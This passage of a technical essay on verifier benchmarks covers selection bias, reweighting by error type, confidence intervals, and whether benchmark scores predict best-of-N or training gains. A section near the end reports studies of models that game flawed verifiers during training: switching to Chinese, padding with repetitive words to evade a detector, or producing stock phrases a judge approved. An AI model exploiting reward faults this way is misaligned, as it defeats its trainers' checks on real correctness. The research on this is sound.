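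Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, a study of language understanding tests. They filtered out the examples that a chosen model found easy, and repeated this with 18 models. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models was sometimes unstable and depended heavily on the filtering model. In smaller experiments with two datasets that people had written to make a particular model fail, that model scored disproportionately badly.

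The filter also kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most contentious labels. To see how selecting for failure does this, suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a model's verdicts are right 95% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The model will appear to fail on 49 solutions with correct labels and 19 with wrong ones. Keeping only these 68 apparent failures would raise the share of wrong labels from 2% to 28%.

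VerifyBench-Hard has some protection against this. Its filter compared models with one another rather than with a label. People then labelled the solutions without seeing the models' verdicts, and they could exclude unsuitable items. A set chosen because a model disagreed with an unchecked answer key lacks this protection.

The standard set may also be slightly unfair to Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 83.25%, well below the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 92.00%. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are correct and a model judges 95% of each kind correctly. It accepts 86 solutions, nearly all correct, and rejects 14, of which 4.5 are correct on average. Taking equal numbers of accepted and rejected solutions greatly overrepresents the correct ones that the model wrongly rejected. After the builder then balances correct and incorrect solutions, the model's expected accuracy is 87%, although its true accuracy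 is 95%. It is unknown how much this affected Llama-3.3-70B. The annotators could also see its preliminary verdicts for this set, which worked in its favour.

A builder who wants a difficult set can reduce the problem by using models from many families to select items, then leaving those models and their close relatives out of the ranking. The builder can also measure difficulty by something other than a verifier's mistakes, such as how often generators solve an item. Whatever the method, publishing a random sample alongside the difficult set helps users see what the filter changed.

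A benchmark can also adjust for difficulty without discarding any answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's justification helps someone judge its answer. Its score gives equal weight to four groups of answers, divided by whether the answer is correct and whether the person judged it rightly before seeing the justification. Easy cases therefore can't dominate the score. However, the groups depend on each person's initial judgments, so two people's scores are not averages over the same easy and hard cases.

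### Which correct solutions to include

The acceptance rate is also a weighted average over different kinds of correct solution. Verifiers often recognise a standard solution more easily than an unusual one. On Ant Group's benchmark, the specialised answer matchers had high accuracy but missed correct answers written in less familiar ways.

VerifierBench (Yin and colleagues, October 2026) tests this side most thoroughly. Its 222 tasks have 4,993 test cases, which are hidden from the models that write the checking programs. Of these cases, 1,566 are valid solutions: one reference solution per task, 840 versions with cosmetic changes, and 504 that solve the task by a different implementation or route.

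Across the 19 models, the average acceptance rate ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and the detection rate from 79.2% to 96.3%. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with an acceptance rate of 67.4% and a detection rate of 94.6%. Plain accuracy on a benchmark with few valid solutions would have made all these verifiers look much better than they are.

The next table shows how often five models' programs accepted each kind of valid solution. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

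| Model that wrote the programs | Reference solutions (%) | Cosmetic changes (%) | Different implementation or route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0 | 59.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.2 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Cosmetic changes made little difference, so adding many of them gives a builder almost no new information. Four of the five models did worse on solutions that used a different implementation or route. Such solutions may be more common in tasks that are harder to check, which could explain some of the drop.

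The drop is no larger because programs that rejected everything accounted for most of the rejected valid solutions. In a separate batch of 222 programs by GPT-6 Astra, 76 accepted no valid solution, 123 accepted all of them and 23 accepted only some. Testing each program on the reference solution alone would have exposed the 76 but could have missed many of the 23.

Several valid solutions may also test the same thing. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected any software patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, though the task allowed such edits. It rejected all four valid patches for that task because each edited such a file. The four patches made the same repair and differed only in presentation, so the four rejections are evidence of a single fault. Yin and colleagues limit the effect of such repetition on the overall score by giving every task equal weight, however many cases it has.

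They also checked that three trivial verifiers would each get at least one of a task's cases wrong: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. Any benchmark builder can run the same check. To pass it, a task needs at least one incorrect solution and two correct ones, one of which differs from the reference.

Yin and colleagues constructed both the valid and invalid solutions, so the proportions don't show how often agents depart from the reference. A benchmark builder could estimate this by sampling correct solutions from several generators and grouping them by approach.

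The mix of tasks also affects the ranking. VerifierBench has 95 tasks in which the program checks an agent's calls to software tools, 80 in which it checks the agent's interactions or the resulting state, and 47 in which it checks a code change. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the first group, Claude Opus 4.8 on the second and Kimi K3 on the third. GPT-6 Astra is first overall without leading any group. If 80% of a user's tasks were of the second kind and the rest were split evenly between the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 would lead GPT-6 Astra by 40.4 to 39.2, on a scale where always giving the same verdict scores 0.

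### Sampling by type and reweighting

A builder rarely knows every user's mix of solutions in advance. The builder can instead sample a set number of errors of each type, measure the detection rate for each type, and average the rates, weighted by each type's share in the target distribution. The same method works for kinds of correct solution, subjects, generators and levels of difficulty. It can also undo deliberate balancing, such as ProcessBench's equal sampling of right and wrong answers, if the builder recorded the original shares.

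Reweighting has a cost in precision. Suppose a benchmark has 100 arithmetic errors and 100 missing justifications, and a user's errors are 80% arithmetic. The arithmetic errors then count for four times as much as the others, and the result depends mainly on half the sample. The effective number of solutions is:

1 / (0.8² / 100 + 0.2² / 100) = 147

The 200 incorrect solutions carry about as much information as 147 drawn at random from the user's own errors. For verifier B, which detects 60% of both types, the margin of error grows from 6.8 to 7.9 points.

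The figure of 147 is exact only when the verifier catches both types equally often, as B does. For verifier A, the reweighted sample is equivalent to about 260 random errors, which is more than its actual size. A random sample might by chance contain too many arithmetic errors, which would raise A's score, and fixing the shares removes this variation. Reweighting therefore loses the most precision for verifiers that catch every type of error equally often.

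An even split between error types also suits more users. If the builder had sampled 160 arithmetic errors and 40 missing justifications, a user whose errors had the opposite mix would get the equivalent of only 62 solutions. With an even split, that user gets the equivalent of 147. This benefit shrinks as the number of types grows. If 200 errors are divided equally among eight types and nearly all of a user's errors are of one type, the score depends on little more than 25 solutions.

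Collecting an even sample of error types can also take a lot of labelling. If 20% of a generator's errors are missing justifications and the rest are arithmetic errors, finding 100 missing justifications means labelling about 500 incorrect solutions, plus all the correct ones found along the way. An even sample needs only 100 of the 400 arithmetic errors, but the builder should keep the other 300 and weight the errors to correct for the imbalance. Stratified sampling reduces labelling only if something easy to obtain, such as the subject or the generator, predicts the error type before an expert reads the solution.

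Users usually estimate their shares from a small labelled sample of their own errors. If 80 of 100 errors are arithmetic, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 8 percentage points. This adds roughly 5 points of uncertainty to A's detection rate and none to B's.

Reweighting can't make up for a type of error that is missing from the sample. If 10% of a user's errors are of a kind the benchmark lacks, and the rest have the 80/20 mix, A detects between 70% and 80% of all the errors, depending on how many of the missing kind it catches. In VerifierBench, screening removed all 37 tasks from one source, Terminal-Bench, mostly because that source's checker counted skipped tests as passes. This was a good reason to remove them, but the benchmark's scores can no longer be reweighted for a user with tasks of that kind. VerifyBench-Hard likewise has no solutions on which its five models were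 unanimous, so its scores can't be reweighted to cover ordinary solutions or mistakes that all five accepted.

A benchmark can also include a type but lack its hardest examples. If all of its arithmetic errors come from weak generators, the benchmark will probably overstate how many of a strong generator's arithmetic errors the verifier detects, even when arithmetic errors have the right weight. The builder can divide each type further by generator, but still has to sample and label the missing solutions.

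## Checking whether the scores predict a verifier's usefulness

A benchmark helps people choose a verifier only if verifiers that score higher on it also do better in the intended use. A builder can test this by ranking several verifiers by benchmark score and by performance in that use, then comparing the two rankings. The second ranking needs its own measure of success, such as the accuracy of the solutions a verifier picks in best-of-N, or the accuracy of a model after training against the verifier.

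### Best-of-8 against ProcessBench

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran this test on PRMs in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made eight attempts at every problem in seven test sets. Each PRM scored every attempt by multiplying the scores it gave the steps, and it succeeded on a problem if the attempt it scored highest had the right final answer. The same PRMs then had to locate first errors in ProcessBench.

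Three of the PRMs were each trained on labels from a different source. One used Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues from a step eight times and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Another used labels from a language model that judged each step, and the third used labels from the human annotators of PRM800K.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench balanced F1 (%) |
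|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite, but the best-of-8 scores are only a point apart. More than two thirds of that point comes from one test set, Minerva Math. All three PRMs did worse than majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2%.

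The paper also reports a larger disagreement between best-of-8 and ProcessBench results. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which gives a whole solution a single score, reached 68.9% in best-of-8, just behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 69.3%. On ProcessBench, the first model scored 38.9% and the second 78.3%. Someone choosing a verifier for best-of-8 by its ProcessBench score would have rejected the second-best one available.

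Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Best-of-8 gives these full credit, so overlooking the wrong steps doesn't lower a PRM's score. On the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels from an older dataset located 3.8% of the errors, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, while the PRM trained on human labels located 38.2%.

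They also found that some PRMs had come to judge mainly the answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions. Multiplying the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judged labels, while PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did better when only the last step's score counted. A best-of-8 result therefore depends on both the PRM and the rule for combining its step scores.

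The main explanation needs a qualification, because a strict verifier loses a point in best-of-8 only if it prefers a wrong answer to a right answer with flawed reasoning. If one of the eight attempts is entirely sound, the verifier can pick it without losing the point. The conflict between strictness and the best-of-8 score should therefore be worst on hard problems, where sound attempts are rare. A user who needs sound reasoning can avoid this conflict by having experts read the selected solutions instead of checking only the answers.

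### Newer comparisons

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, made a similar comparison with newer models and added training. Their PRM, RSP, estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. They compared it with methods including Supervised PRM, which learns only from human labels on steps, and OVM, which learns only from whether the final answer is right.

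| Verifier | ProcessBench balanced F1 (%) | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 70.5 | 74.1 | 63.3 |
| RSP | 65.8 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Joint-Supervised PRM | 61.5 | 73.6 | 63.1 |
| Supervised PRM | 56.6 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| CRM with outcome labels | 46.3 | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| OVM | 37.6 | 73.9 | 62.9 |
| Pseudo-Label PRM | 2.1 | 66.1 | 61.8 |

The best-of-N column shows averages over six generators and five values of N, from 8 to 128. A single attempt is right 64.4% of the time.

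A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Calculated from the table, the correlation is 0.71 between ProcessBench and best-of-N, 0.64 between ProcessBench and training, and 0.86 between best-of-N and training. With seven verifiers, a correlation of 0.71 could be due to chance. It also depends on the verifiers at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the four ranked third to sixth on ProcessBench, the correlation with best-of-N is −0.4.

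OVM trails Supervised PRM by 19 points on ProcessBench but leads it by almost 5 points in best-of-N. Its best-of-N lead is largest when the generator is a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In that case, Supervised PRM's picks were right 46.0% of the time, below the 51.6% for a single attempt, while OVM's were right 62.4%. Gan and colleagues point out that the annotators of PRM800K stopped at the first error, whereas newer models often correct themselves. A PRM trained on those labels may give low scores to solutions that recover from a mistake, although an unfamiliar writing style could also explain the result.

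The training column covers a narrower use of PRMs than its title suggests, because the PRM scored steps only when all eight attempts at a problem had failed an answer check. Training with the answer check alone gave 63.0%. Only three PRMs improved on that, and they are the top three on ProcessBench. This is some evidence that ProcessBench scores predict a PRM's usefulness in training, though OVM was only 0.1 points below the result for the answer check alone.

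Other benchmarks have predicted usefulness better. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared its scores for 113 models with their results in use and found that the scores strongly predicted best-of-N performance. Results in training also depended on whether the reward model and the generator came from the same lineage.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² above 0.92 between verifiers' accuracy on its benchmark and the gains from training with them. The benchmark uses 2,530 college-level solutions to test whether a verifier rejects right answers that come from wrong reasoning. The correlation is based on only five verifiers, so an R² of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.99.

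Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that on tasks without a single right answer, a verifier's score was more weakly linked to its usefulness in training. Their verifiers checked medical, legal and financial responses against lists of criteria (rubrics). Each verifier's score was its agreement with three strong models used as reference judges, measured by the usual F1. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B scored 0.76, but Qwen3-8B did equally well after training with either. Qwen3-8B also scored about 0.76 as a verifier, but training on its own judgments left it worse than when it started. The weakest verifier, LFM2 24B, scored 0.54, and training with it gave poor results.

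Agreement thus helped identify a very weak verifier but did not predict the failure at 0.76. That failure may have occurred because the model was judging itself, but Plesner and colleagues don't establish a cause. They note that F1 counts every criterion equally, whereas the reward gives the criteria different weights and training then compares responses to the same question. The reference judges also graded the trained models, so a bias that a verifier shares with those judges could look like a real improvement.

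### Which errors survive a filter

Using a verifier changes the mix of errors, because the verifier removes some types more often than others. Among the incorrect solutions it accepts:

share of a type = (share before filtering × miss rate) / (sum of the same product over all types)

Verifier A from the previous section misses 10% of arithmetic errors and 70% of missing justifications. If 1,000 incorrect solutions have the 80/20 mix, A accepts 80 of the 800 with arithmetic errors and 140 of the 200 with missing justifications. Missing justifications are therefore 20% of the generator's errors but 64% of the errors A accepts. Verifier B misses 40% of both types, so it leaves the mix unchanged but accepts 400 incorrect solutions, compared with 220 for A.

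This affects the choice of a second verifier. Another verifier with A's rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to A's within each type, would catch 78% of the original errors but 114 of the 220 that A missed, or 52%. B would catch 132 of those 220, or 60%, so B is the better second check even though A is the better first one. A benchmark for second checks, including those by human reviewers, should draw its errors from solutions that the first verifier accepted.

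Best-of-N selection is harsher because it keeps only the highest-scoring attempt. If one attempt in 100 contains an error but scores higher than every correct solution, the chance of drawing at least one such attempt is 8% with N = 8 and 72% with N = 128. So a verifier can detect close to 99% of errors and still often pick a wrong solution when N is large.

### When the generator learns from the verdicts

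In training, the generator learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than the error rate.

Random errors are the milder kind. They are unrelated to anything in a response except whether it is correct, and they weaken the learning signal by a factor of:

J = acceptance rate + detection rate − 1

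An acceptance rate of 90% and a detection rate of 80% give J = 0.7. J is the summary score that Yin and colleagues use, but with a maximum of 1 instead of 100. In theory, a model still learns as long as J is above zero, only more slowly. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, so J does not predict the outcome for every model.

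Systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, which a model can learn to produce or avoid. Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by adding known faults to a perfect verifier of decimal arithmetic. They trained two small models from the Qwen and OLMo families with one fault at a time.

| Fault in the verifier | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy at moderate rates |
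| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in English | A longer delay, after which the model improves |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

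Error rates at the start of training would predict these results poorly. The verifier that rejected English accepted almost no answers at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive words.

Two properties of the keywords largely explained the results: how often the model already used them, and whether responses containing them tended to be better or worse than average. "Certainly" introduced mostly sound arithmetic, whereas "python" led to the made-up program results described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean verifier.

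In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted nearby answers to those on one side of the right answer. This lowered its initial false acceptance rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These are written faults on one simple task, so they show what can happen but not how often. There are natural examples both of models learning to exploit faults and of models not exploiting them more as training continues. The survey includes a language model judge that approved responses beginning with stock phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, described earlier, the model did not exploit the faults more over time.

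A builder can look for this problem by training a model briefly against the verifier, then labelling a sample of its new outputs and measuring the detection rate again. The labels need care, because even thorough tests can reject a program that isn't wrong. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that weak tests had accepted and more thorough tests had rejected. As the audit rules improved, the share confirmed as wrong fell from 69% to 48%. The other rejections had different causes, such as faults in the extra tests or inputs that broke the problem's rules.

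Improvement after training can also be a misleading measure of a verifier. In another experiment in the survey, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. A fair test of usefulness should therefore include a run with random rewards, problems newer than the model, and more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

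### What real attempts add to synthetic rewrites

*Where the Verifier Fails*, the audit of answer matchers mentioned earlier, rewrote reference answers without changing their value, so any rejection by a verifier was a mistake. This method can produce any number of labelled cases without human work. It doesn't show how often a generator writes answers in those forms, or whether a verifier makes the same mistake on several attempts at one problem.

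Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied both on real attempts. GRPO is a training method that has a model attempt a problem several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others. Xin did no training but sampled the same way, collecting eight attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B at each of 24,998 mathematics problems.

On the synthetic rewrites, the most and least tolerant verifiers differed by about 41 points. On the real attempts, the strictest of four rule-based verifiers accepted 24.7% and the most lenient 26.3%. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because most of the real attempts were wrong, but they suggest that the awkward formats are much rarer in this model's output than in the rewrites.

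Xin estimates that verifier errors within a group of eight have a correlation of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). The effective number of independent attempts is then:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Spaces and punctuation caused most of the false rejections in the synthetic test, so the forms that produced the most mistakes there are not the ones whose mistakes occur together.

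Clustered mistakes matter in GRPO because it trains the model on differences in reward within a group of attempts. If a verifier wrongly rejects all eight attempts in a group, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Using more verifiers doesn't make the attempts less alike.

The 0.53 estimate probably reflects problem difficulty as well as verifier error. Attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together whatever the verifier does, and Xin did not separate out this effect. The estimate also comes from the rule-based verdicts and the answer keys, not from the 5,556 attempts that people labelled for another part of the study. Repeating the analysis on the labelled attempts, with problems grouped by difficulty, would give a clearer answer.

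### How precise the scores are

For a verifier that detects 80 of 100 incorrect solutions, the standard error of the detection rate is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points

The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 88%. This treats the solutions as independent, which they rarely are if several respond to the same problem. With 2.5 solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same problem, the standard error becomes:

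4 × √(1 + 1.5 × 0.3) = 4.8 points

The 100 solutions then carry as much information as 69 independent ones. With eight solutions per problem and a correlation as high as 0.53, the standard error would be 8.7 points.

The formula assumes the same number of solutions for every problem. If the numbers differ, a builder can instead draw problems at random with replacement, keep all the solutions to each, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores is the confidence interval. This method also works for balanced F1, which has no equally simple formula.

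When two verifiers judge the same solutions, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Suppose one detects 80 of 100 errors and the other 70. If different solutions had produced the two results, the difference of 10 points would have a standard error of 6.1, and it could easily be chance. But suppose they judged the same solutions, and the first caught 13 errors that the second missed, while the second caught 3 that the first missed. The standard error is then:

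√((0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10²) / 100) = 3.9 points

A difference of 10 points is now fairly good evidence that the first verifier is better. The calculation needs each verifier's verdict on every solution, not just the totals.

Results on small groups need confidence intervals even when the verifier gets a perfect score. A verifier that catches all 30 errors of some type in a benchmark could still miss up to about 10% of all errors of that type. None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels or a change of generator, and adding more solutions of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem.

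### What the documentation should state

Other people can judge a benchmark's errors only if they can trace where the errors came from and recalculate the scores for their own use. Besides the details of sampling, filtering and prompts listed earlier, the documentation should state:

- The use that the benchmark is meant to predict. If the builder tested the prediction, it should name the verifiers, the measure of success and the results on both sides.
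- Whether each error is natural or written. For a written error, it should say who or what wrote it, under which instructions, and whether the builder regenerated the later steps.
- What counts as an error, including the rules for missing justifications, for steps that follow from a mistake and for mistakes that the solution later repairs.
- How many people or models labelled each solution, whether they saw the reference answer, how often they agreed before any discussion, and what a second labelling of a random sample found.
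- Which models helped to select the items, and what happened to the flawed ones.
- The share of each error type before and after selection, with the weights behind any combined score.
- The acceptance and detection rates for each type and generator, with the number of solutions and problems behind each rate and an interval that allows for several solutions per problem.
- The version, settings and threshold of every verifier tested, and whether it or a close relative helped to write, select or label the items.

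When a verifier is used to train a model, Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the verifier's error rates on that model's outputs at the start and end of training.

The builder should publish the individual verdicts with the labels and problem identifiers. Users can then reweight the error types, compare two verifiers on the same solutions, or correct a label and see whether the ranking changes, all without rerunning the verifiers.
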